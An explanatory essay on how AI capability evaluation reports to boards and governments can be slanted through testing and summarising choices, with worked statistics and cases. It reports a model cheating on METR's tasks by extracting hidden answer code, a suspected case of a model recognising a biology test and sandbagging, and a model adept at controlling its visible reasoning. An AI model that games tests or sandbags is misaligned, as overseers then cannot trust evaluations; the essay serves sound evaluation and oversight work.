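# How to check that AI capability evaluation reports to boards and governments are not systematically slanted

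## What is a slanted capability report, and who is misled by it?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as solving software tasks, breaking into a computer network or giving expert help in biology. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside firms, non-profits and government institutes run their own. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that researchers typically give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. If a system is very good at hacking or biology, its developer may restrict what the public can do with it.

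The people who make the largest decisions about AI rarely run or read capability tests. A company board, a trustee, a minister or an official is a *principal*, someone who must decide based on a report without the training to redo the work behind it. A report can mislead a principal even if every statement in it is true, because the choices behind it may all lean the same way. *Slant* is error that tends in one direction across the choices in a report, or across a run of reports, whether or not anyone intended it. Upward slant makes a system look more capable than the evidence shows, and downward slant makes it look less capable. Either can do harm. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that governments need thorough documentation to avoid both too much caution and too little.

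A score depends on the testers' effort as well as on the model. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its best performance, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. A model that fails on one unaided attempt may succeed on the twentieth with a good *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. McCaslin and colleagues note that when a published score is low, readers may be unable to tell whether the model or the elicitation was weak.

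Scores matter most near a *threshold*, a level of capability at which a developer's own rules or the law require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets it if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. No single score is enough to determine whether a model meets this threshold. Developers publish the evidence in a *system card*, which accompanies a model and describes its tests and their results. In a *risk report*, they go further and argue how large the risk from their models is.

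### From transcript to briefing

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point in AI. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The two directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's own testing body, had briefed him in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which is four pages long according to EconoTimes' *GOV.UK Publishes Four-Page AI Security Institute Letter to Burnham* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he also talked to AISI and to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading developers.

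TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that AISI shared new findings with Burnham before he spoke. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in, and given OpenAI's models the task of taking control of part of it. The evidence begins with the *raw transcript*, the full record of what a model wrote, which commands it ran and what came back. No minister and few specialists will read a transcript, because it is so long. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

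A rule then turns each transcript into a *score*. Here the goal was to recover the scrambled password of one administrator account. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts; its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. Even at this stage, someone has chosen whether to count an unfinished run as a failure or exclude it.

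*Interpretation*, the step from a score to what it means, leaves more room for slant. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that early test results for GPT-6 Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September it had concluded that the model met the threshold, partly because Astra had built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside firm Irregular, also describes meaningful risk to real systems but reports no successful attack on fully hardened targets. These findings can both be right, because the threshold depends on the word "hardened" and testers can reasonably disagree about which targets count as hardened.

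The *technical report* presents the interpretation together with the conditions that qualify it. AISI listed many such conditions for Zero Energy. It had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, the network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These conditions make the result a poor guide to an attack on a real company with a competent security team. Other caveats mean the result may understate what the models can do, because a better harness, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved their performance.

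An *executive summary* has room for few of these. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's blog post, which called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The phrase fairly describes how much more the models might do with more effort, but a hurried reader could take it as a claim about real networks. Officials took care not to make that claim. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warning against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Developers condense their documents in the same way. The section on dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts on page 71, while OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reduces the card to seven points.

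The last stage is the *spoken briefing*. Burnham kept the hedge when he read AISI's conclusion to the MPs. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he quoted the directors as believing, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) changed the hedge to "though is not certain". The change is small, but "not certain" expresses less doubt than "highly uncertain".

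A principal usually sees only the summary and the briefing. Burnham had four pages and some conversations, and a director with an hour for a whole agenda will not reach page 71. A specialist who distrusts a summary can go back a stage or two and correct for what is missing, but the principal cannot, and so accepts in full a slant that the specialist would discount. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which testers would state in advance which decisions their results should inform and which uses readers should avoid.

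### Four ways for a result to be wrong

*Random error* is variation that doesn't consistently push results higher or lower. GPT-6.2 Astra attacked the same network twelve times. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, and the median was about 15 hours. More runs would give different times, some longer and some shorter.

A *one-directional error* moves results the same way each time. For example, the router fault on Zero Energy made the task easier for every model that used it, and a thirteenth run on the same network would have had the same fault. AISI did not intend the fault, and disclosed it. Another example comes from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the problems might have been in the model's training data, so it built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed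 flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) later reported that the same model succeeded 31.5% of the time on an internal test using flaws from the same period. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the newer flaws may be harder and the scoring may differ.

Errors of this kind can also make a model look less capable than it is. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models on biology, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra. A voluntary standard among evaluators puts the time often needed at 20 or more business days. Rushed testers are more likely to miss an ability than to credit the model with one it lacks.

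*Selective reporting* means publishing some tests, runs or analyses and leaving out others because of what they showed. Withholding details for security reasons is different, because the choice doesn't depend on the results. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to withhold details of biological tests that could help an attacker, and to show them to an independent body instead. The practices they criticise include reporting scores only for models with safeguards already in place, and comparing a new model with rivals' outdated scores.

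*Falsification* is invention or deliberate alteration of the evidence. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars.

A capability report is slanted if its errors lean in one direction or if it reports selectively in a way that favours one side. Random error is not slant. Falsification usually leans one way too, but it involves a false statement or an altered record that an investigator may be able to find. A slanted report may contain neither, and its author may believe everything in it.

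### Why more reports do not help

A simple model separates slant from noise, the statistician's name for random error:

reported value = true value + slant + noise

Suppose a model truly solves 50% of a set of tasks. Reports from one source run 8 percentage points too high, and chance typically moves each report another 10 points up or down, so a single report might give 47% or 66%. If the chance errors are independent, the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of reports. The average of 25 reports will typically fall within 2 points of 58%, and the average of 100 within 1 point, but averaging does not reduce the 8 points of slant. If *s* is the slant, *σ* the typical size of the noise in one report and *n* the number of reports, the expected squared error of the average is *s*² + *σ*²/*n*, and only the second term falls as *n* grows.

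Extra reports can even make matters worse. After 100 reports, the usual 95% margin runs from about 56% to 60%, which excludes the true value. A principal who has seen that many consistent reports will understandably be confident in the wrong number.

Adding reports from other sources helps if their slants differ. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, on biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found very little progress over the previous model, a firm called Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture. Such disagreement suggests that something other than chance may be at work, but it does not show who is wrong, and the tests may simply have measured different things. Thezvi guesses that the model recognised that it was being tested and did less than its best. If so, the slant comes from the model's behaviour, and pooling results from the tests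 it recognised would not remove it.

The weak point of the formula is the "true value", because a capability has no single true value until somebody specifies the test conditions, such as whether safeguards are on, whether the model gets one attempt or fifty, and whether it gets $50 or $50,000 of computing. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are on. The same score is therefore reasonable for an official worried about stolen or jailbroken models, but slanted upward for an official who wants to know what an ordinary subscriber can do today.

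### Who gains from which direction

Developers benefit from upward slant when they are selling products or raising money. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed that the model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then seeking funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut.

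Developers have a reason to slant reports downward when reaching a capability threshold would bring delays or restrictions. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections for a model at the Critical level, and it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group. It restricted GPT-6.2 further and, Infobae reports, conceded that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Governments can impose heavier restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how US export controls led the company to suspend two models for all users on 12 June 2026; access returned on 1 July. Those controls were not a threshold in a developer's own rules, but a board that remembers them has a motive to prefer reports that make a model look less dangerous. One company can therefore want the same model to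 look strong at financial modelling and weak at hacking.

Evaluators also have interests in both directions. METR, a non-profit tester, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, according to NPR. That could lead it to soften unwelcome findings. But an evaluator's work matters more if people believe the models are powerful. Government agencies must defend their budgets, and alarming results help them do so. AISI's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, by AP's figures. An agency whose government has staked its policy on winning a race has reason to prefer reassuring results. Frightening results suit campaigners for strict rules, while results showing weak capabilities suit critics who regard the industry's claims as hype. Principals have interests too, since a minister who has already chosen a policy will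 welcome a report that supports it.

An author's interest in a finding is a reason to check the report, but it doesn't prove that the report is slanted. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find that GPT-6 Astra fell short of the Critical level, and "hardened" was vague enough that it could have argued this, yet it declared the threshold met. A suspicious reader can attribute that finding to self-interest too, because a model too dangerous for general use is also an impressive product. If self-interest can account for either finding, it can't show which way the report leans. A checker can still use it to decide where to start, by looking first at the choices that the author stood to gain from and that nobody outside could see.

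## How can a report be slanted when every number in it is correct?

A number in a capability report is correct if it accurately records what happened under the conditions of the test. But the author chose those conditions, usually from several defensible options. Eight choices matter most: how much effort to put into elicitation, which harness to use, how many attempts to allow, which tests to report, which humans to compare the model with, how to score, what to do with runs that went wrong, and what score counts as "capable". A report that rests on a staff survey involves further choices, such as how to word the questions and whose answers to follow up. If each of the eight choices has two reasonable options, 2⁸ = 256 different reports on the same model could all be correct. If each choice moves the headline score by 3 percentage points and the effects add up, the highest and lowest scores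 differ by 24 points.

Researchers have complained about such choices for decades. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed forty years of criticism of testing in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. It sorted the criticism into 22 recurring concerns and found that institutional checklists leave many of them out. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), written by maintainers of a software library for running such tests, said the field's accepted practices were documented obscurely or not at all. In July 2024 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan examined announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* He thought outright fraud was rare and specific claims about benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) were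 almost always correct, but he found the headlines misleading.

### Elicitation effort

Many current models have a setting for how much they reason before they act. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much this setting can change a score. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the ARC Prize foundation, consists of small, unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. With the foundation's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum. More effort did not always raise the score, since the model scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none", about twice its result at low effort. The low-effort run also cost more than the maximum-effort run, at $38,166 against $26,098.

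Too little effort makes a model look weak. If the weakly elicited model is the older one in a comparison, it also makes progress look fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page, gives Astra 39.0% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5% on the replacement that OpenAI built for ExploitBench, a sevenfold gain. A footnote explains that the 5.5% is an artefact of a limit of 300 turns, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. On that figure the gain is a little over threefold. (It is unclear whether the 31.5% that Infobae later reported for Astra came from the same settings.)

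A model scores higher against its rivals when evaluators put more effort into getting good results from it than from them. Chan gives the example of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, which scored 88.7% on a general knowledge test when prompted to reason step by step. OpenAI compared this with rivals' scores obtained without that prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI's caption described how GPT-4o had been prompted but obscured the fact that the other models were tested without that prompt.

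### Harness

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark scores efficiency as well as success. According to its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model's score on a single level of a game is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions. If a human needed 10 actions, a model that took 20 gets 25%, and one that took 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level counts as zero.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the foundation's semi-private games, which are held back for testing. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows long. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none".

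ARC Prize published both results, labelled them, and explained that they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. There is a good argument for each. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the generic harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing those two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Since ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex use the same settings, a board that wants to know what the product can do should probably prefer the higher figure.

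The argument against special harnesses is that a score may partly reflect the ability of the people who built the harness. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the full public set. In a variant of one game, a harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. A report that quoted only the first game would make the model look capable of something it could do only with a strategy people had worked out for it. OpenAI says that its two changes don't target ARC-AGI-3, and their use in ordinary products supports that.

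Mixing harnesses in one comparison is more misleading than using either harness for both models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had included it. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch table also puts the two scores side by side, with a footnote about Astra's harness that a summary can easily omit. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an enormous gain.

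### Number of attempts

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any task in a set on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A tester who counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds would report about 83%, because the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. A stricter tester who counts only tasks solved in all five attempts would report about 0.2%, which is 0.3⁵. Both figures would be correct, and so would 30%, the success rate for a single attempt.

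Real attempts are rarely independent, because some tasks are easier for a model than others. If the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, five attempts still give 30%. The 83% expected from five independent attempts is therefore a ceiling. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Four independent attempts would have given 96%. A reader can't work out the score for several attempts from the score for one, so the author has to measure both.

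The right number of attempts to score depends on how the system will be used. A hacker can usually see whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't, so a single-attempt score understates the danger. But if a clinic acts on the first answer, a score that counts any success within five attempts would overstate the product's reliability.

Readers also don't see every attempt when testers try several setups and report only one. Suppose testers try ten equally good combinations of prompt and tools, each on 100 tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below, so the best setup will score about 58% and the worst about 42%. Reporting only the best or only the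 worst therefore slants the report by about 8 points, upward or downward.

In practice, some setups are better than others, and elicitation is meant to find them. But the highest score reflects both the setup's quality and luck. Testers can separate the two by running the chosen setup again on fresh tasks, where the gain from luck should disappear.

Developers follow different conventions for which score to report. OpenAI states that the scores on its launch page are "the maximum at any effort". This made little difference for ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, where the best of the six effort levels gave 99.9% and the highest level gave 98.6%. Steel.dev, a website that compiles published scores, lists one computer-use result for Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the best of three runs and one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the average of five. In the example with 100 tasks, taking the best of three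 would add about 4 points.

### Choice of tests

OpenAI's launch page gives five cybersecurity results for GPT-6 Astra: 100% on ExploitBench, 88.0% on SRE-Bench, 85.4% on SEC-Bench Pro, 42.4% on ExploitGym and 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench that uses recent software flaws. A report's author could quote only the 100% to impress or alarm a minister, or only the 39.0% to reassure one. OpenAI published all five, along with results from tests on which a rival did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, for example, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

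The difficulty of a test can also slant a report, even before anyone selects among results. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, emails and bank records. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a version of the older OSWorld, where the median task takes a person about two minutes. It completes 20.6% of the new tasks, where the median is about 1.6 hours of a person's time. Reporting only the first score would suggest that computer use is close to solved, while reporting only the second might lead a board to dismiss a tool that handles short tasks well.

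Very easy and very hard tests can both hide growth in capability. Once every new model scores near 100%, further improvement can barely raise the score. On a set of tasks that no model can finish, scores stay at zero until models have already improved a lot.

### Human baseline

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize (2026) announced: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. The human figure means that people can solve every game. Ten people tried each one, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had solved completely. The AI figure comes from a formula that measures efficiency. OpenAI estimated from the official logs of play that the average human tester scored 48% on that formula. The 38.3% that OpenAI obtained for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore well under half of human performance if the human score is 100%, but about four-fifths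 of it if the human score is 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a lower human bar, but its estimate is compatible with the 100%, because each game could be solved by someone even though the average tester was much less efficient than the formula's baseline.

ARC Prize also changed its baseline for each level on 14 April, from the second-best human player to the median one (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 10 actions, the median player in 15 and a model in 20. The change raises the model's score for that level from 25% to 56%, although the model's behaviour is the same. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the sensible reason that one unusually efficient, perhaps lucky, run should not set the standard for everybody.

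The median still leaves out players who didn't complete the level. ARC Prize found that Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. Leaving those players out, if anything, understates how Astra compares with an ordinary player. An author can make a model look strong by comparing it with hurried novices, or weak by comparing it with the best specialists available, and truthfully call either group "humans".

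### Scoring rule

OSWorld 2.0 checks each task at about 27 points on average and produces two scores. The *partial* score gives credit for each check that the model passes, and the *all-or-nothing* score counts a task only if every check passes. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, writes the rules out. If *sᵢ* is the share of credit earned on task *i*, between 0 and 1, and there are *N* tasks, then

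partial score = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_N) / *N*

all-or-nothing score = 100 × (number of tasks with *sᵢ* = 1) / *N*

Nobody can convert one into the other without the results for each task. An agent that finishes two tasks out of ten and gets halfway through the other eight has a partial score of 60% and an all-or-nothing score of 20%. An agent that finishes five and gets nowhere on the rest has 50% on both. Each agent wins under one of the rules, and something similar happened with real models in *OSWorld 2.0*:

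| Model (several actions allowed per step) | All-or-nothing | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 when partial credit is given, but much lower when only finished tasks count. Whether an improvement shows up can also depend on the scoring rule. When the testers let Opus 4.7 take several actions per step instead of one, its all-or-nothing score rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its partial-credit score stayed at about 49%.

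Both scores are legitimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, charts the all-or-nothing score and keeps the partial score in its data file. Steel.dev ranks models by the partial score, in part because it shows differences between them more clearly. An employer who wants finished work should look at completed tasks. An official worried about misuse also has reason to look at partial progress, since a competent person might complete the remaining steps.

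A report can mislead with correct numbers by comparing different kinds of score. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, and labels it a partial score on the subset of tasks that work without internet access (82 of the 108, according to *RSIAgent*). Comparing it with Claude Opus 4.8's 20.6%, which is not a partial score, would suggest that performance had more than tripled. Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% is a closer match, though it comes from the full set of tasks and an earlier release of the benchmark.

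Even partial scores for the same model vary. For Claude Opus 5, Steel.dev lists 70.6% from Anthropic and 68.3% from Snorkel AI, a firm that helped create the benchmark. Vellum, a software vendor's blog, gives 75.4%, taken from Anthropic's later announcement of Fable 5.1. That score apparently comes from a run for which Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. The 7-point difference between the lowest and highest scores is larger than many of the gaps between competing models.

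### Runs that went wrong

METR (2026) faced an awkward version of this choice in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a *50% time horizon*, which is its estimate of the length of task, timed by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. To make the estimate, METR gives the model more than a hundred software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model ran for 11 hours, which is a common misreading.

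Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with that harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one case Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then had three ways to treat such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
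|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may push the estimate down, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as a success pushes the estimate up, because finding an answer key is a different skill from writing the program. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which explains the very wide interval. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the longest tasks take a person about a day, so a horizon of 270 hours is far longer than any task in the test.

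METR published all three estimates and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A report that quoted only the 11.3-hour estimate would be correctly citing the result of METR's standard method, but it would give readers far too much confidence in the number.

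Refusals raise the same problem. Claude Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block some requests in biology and cybersecurity, and testers can have another model answer those requests instead. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes tests in which two older Claude models did this. On a test called SRE Bench, they helped with 195 of 262 tasks, and the score was 22.90%. When Vals AI counted all 195 as failures, the score fell to 10.69%. The higher score partly reflects what the older models can do, and the lower one includes refusals counted as inability. An official can't learn from either score what Claude Fable 5.1 could do without its safeguards.

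A tester might not notice the substitution. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that with the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic's coding tool automatically passed flagged requests to an older model. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. OpenAI instead left the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry comparisons because they refused most of the questions.

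### Where "capable" begins

A report can give correct scores and still be slanted by which threshold it emphasizes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. Both "The model has crossed a weapons threshold" and "the model remains below the novel-weapons threshold" summarize that judgement accurately, but a minister would react very differently to them.

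Authors must also decide how to treat a result that reaches a threshold on a test they doubt. A version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to show differences between strong models and used simulated people as its targets. Those objections are reasonable, but a checker should ask whether Anthropic would also have raised them against a low score. If high scores on a weak test are treated as inconclusive but low scores as reassuring, the report is biased toward finding low capability, whatever the model scores.

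The threshold for statistical significance can also slant a report. Chan describes a study in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, divided into five stages. With access to the model, students did better at three stages and experts did better at all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate questions and applied a correction that made the standard of proof five times stricter, in effect allowing a 1% chance of a false alarm instead of the usual 5%. It reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task, and that adding them together gave a significant result. Such corrections guard against flukes, which are more likely across five separate tests, but here the cautious choice also made the model look less dangerous.

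METR's 50% time horizon depends on a chosen threshold. A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts, but far too low for a company that wants to hand over work without checking it. If METR required 80%, the same runs would give a shorter horizon.

### When the model recognises the test

People make all eight of these choices, but the model's own behaviour can also make a report wrong, as in thezvi's guess about GPT-6.2 Astra and its biology tests. If a model deliberately underperforms in a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*, its score will be too low even if the author picked a fair harness, allowed enough attempts and reported everything.

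A model can recognise a test without underperforming in it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment but didn't report that it had held back. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, which is somewhat reassuring. However, Anthropic also describes the model as among the most capable it has tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

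If a model does hold back on a test, the report will mislead its reader even though the author has not slanted it. An inspector who reviews the author's choices will find nothing wrong, and a second team that repeats the test may well get the same low score.

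## What changes when results are condensed for a board or a minister?

Whoever condenses a report makes a second set of choices, on top of the eight that went into the score. Here is an invented finding of the kind a technical report might contain:

> Testers gave a new model 50 tasks in breaking into computer networks, with one attempt at each. Working alone, it completed 9 (18%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 31%). Its predecessor completed 7, and chance could explain the difference. In a secondary test with hints from a human expert, the new model completed 24 tasks and its predecessor completed 13. The testers had four days, and they estimated a roughly 70% chance that a longer test would have raised the unaided score.

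An author with a reason to alarm a minister could condense it like this:

> With an expert's hints, the new model completed nearly half of the intrusion tasks, up from about a quarter for its predecessor. Even unaided, its success rate could be as high as 31%, and the testers think a longer test would probably have raised its score.

An author with a reason to reassure the same minister could write:

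> Working alone, the new model failed 41 of 50 intrusion tasks. The testers found no significant evidence of improvement over its predecessor, and the true success rate could be as low as 10%.

A fairer summary needs more words:

> Without help, the new model completed 9 of 50 intrusion tasks (18%, with a plausible range of 10% to 31%) and its predecessor completed 7, a difference that could be due to chance. With hints from an expert, the new model completed 24 and its predecessor 13. The testers had only four days, and they estimate about a 70% chance that more time would have raised the unaided score.

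Checking any of the three summaries against the technical report would find no errors. But the first took its headline from the secondary test and omitted the unaided score, while the second omitted both the hints and the four-day limit. Both also gave only the end of the range that suited their message.

The phrase "no significant evidence of improvement" is especially misleading, because a hurried reader will take it to mean that the model has not improved. Suppose the new model's true success rate were 28%, double its predecessor's 14%. With 50 tasks for each model, a standard significance test would miss that doubling about 60% of the time. If nothing had changed, the test would find no significant difference 95% of the time. A minister who initially thought a doubling and no change equally likely should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or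 about 39%. A minister who reads the result as "no improvement" lowers it to zero.

### What spin does to readers

Medical researchers call this kind of reporting *spin*. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* defines it as describing a treatment as effective or beneficial when the results were not positive, "intentionally or not". Two of the types it lists resemble the slanted summaries above: emphasising a significant secondary result, and claiming that two treatments are equivalent because a trial found no significant difference between them.

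Spin is common in reports of trials whose main result was disappointing. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined 93 such reports on heart treatments and found spin in the conclusions of 48% of the abstracts and 54% of the full papers, so the shortness of abstracts can't be the whole explanation. These rates depend on judgement because, as *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* points out, it isn't always easy to tell a balanced account from an attempt to mislead.

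Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested whether spin changes readers' minds, in what a later review identified as the earliest randomised trial of its effect on readers. They took published abstracts of cancer trials in which the main result was not significant but the conclusion had spin, and wrote a second version of each without it. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version, 150 to each. The clinicians, who did not know the hypothesis, rated the benefit of the treatment from 0 to 10.

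Readers of the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points higher on average (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35) and were keener to read the full article. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, so some of them may have sensed that something was wrong. The effect on treatment ratings is modest and the interval almost reaches zero, but these readers were trial authors, investigators and grant reviewers, who should have been hard to sway.

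Spin shifted the ratings of patients and caregivers more than those of cancer specialists. Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019) used news stories about drug studies, and found that spin raised the score for the treatment's benefit by 1.7 to 2.3 points. In the trial with the largest effect, the average was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without. The specialists read abstracts rather than news stories, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much expertise protects readers. Still, a director without technical training is more like the patients than the specialists. Neither experiment measured decisions. A shift of one or two points might matter a great deal when a model is near a threshold, but make no difference when the evidence strongly favors one conclusion.

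### Words for probability

Authors who keep their doubts in a summary often express them with words like "likely", "possible" or "may", which leave the reader to guess the odds. In one survey, 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers assigned probabilities to a list of such expressions. They agreed reasonably well about "likely", "probable" and phrases expressing more certainty, but not about "possible", "might" or "we believe".

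The survey also found that policy officers consistently gave lower probabilities than analysts did. Suppose an analyst writes "probable" to mean 75% and the policy officer takes it to mean 65%. If this happens with every report, the officer's picture is slanted downward, even though the analyst wrote in good faith and the officer read carefully.

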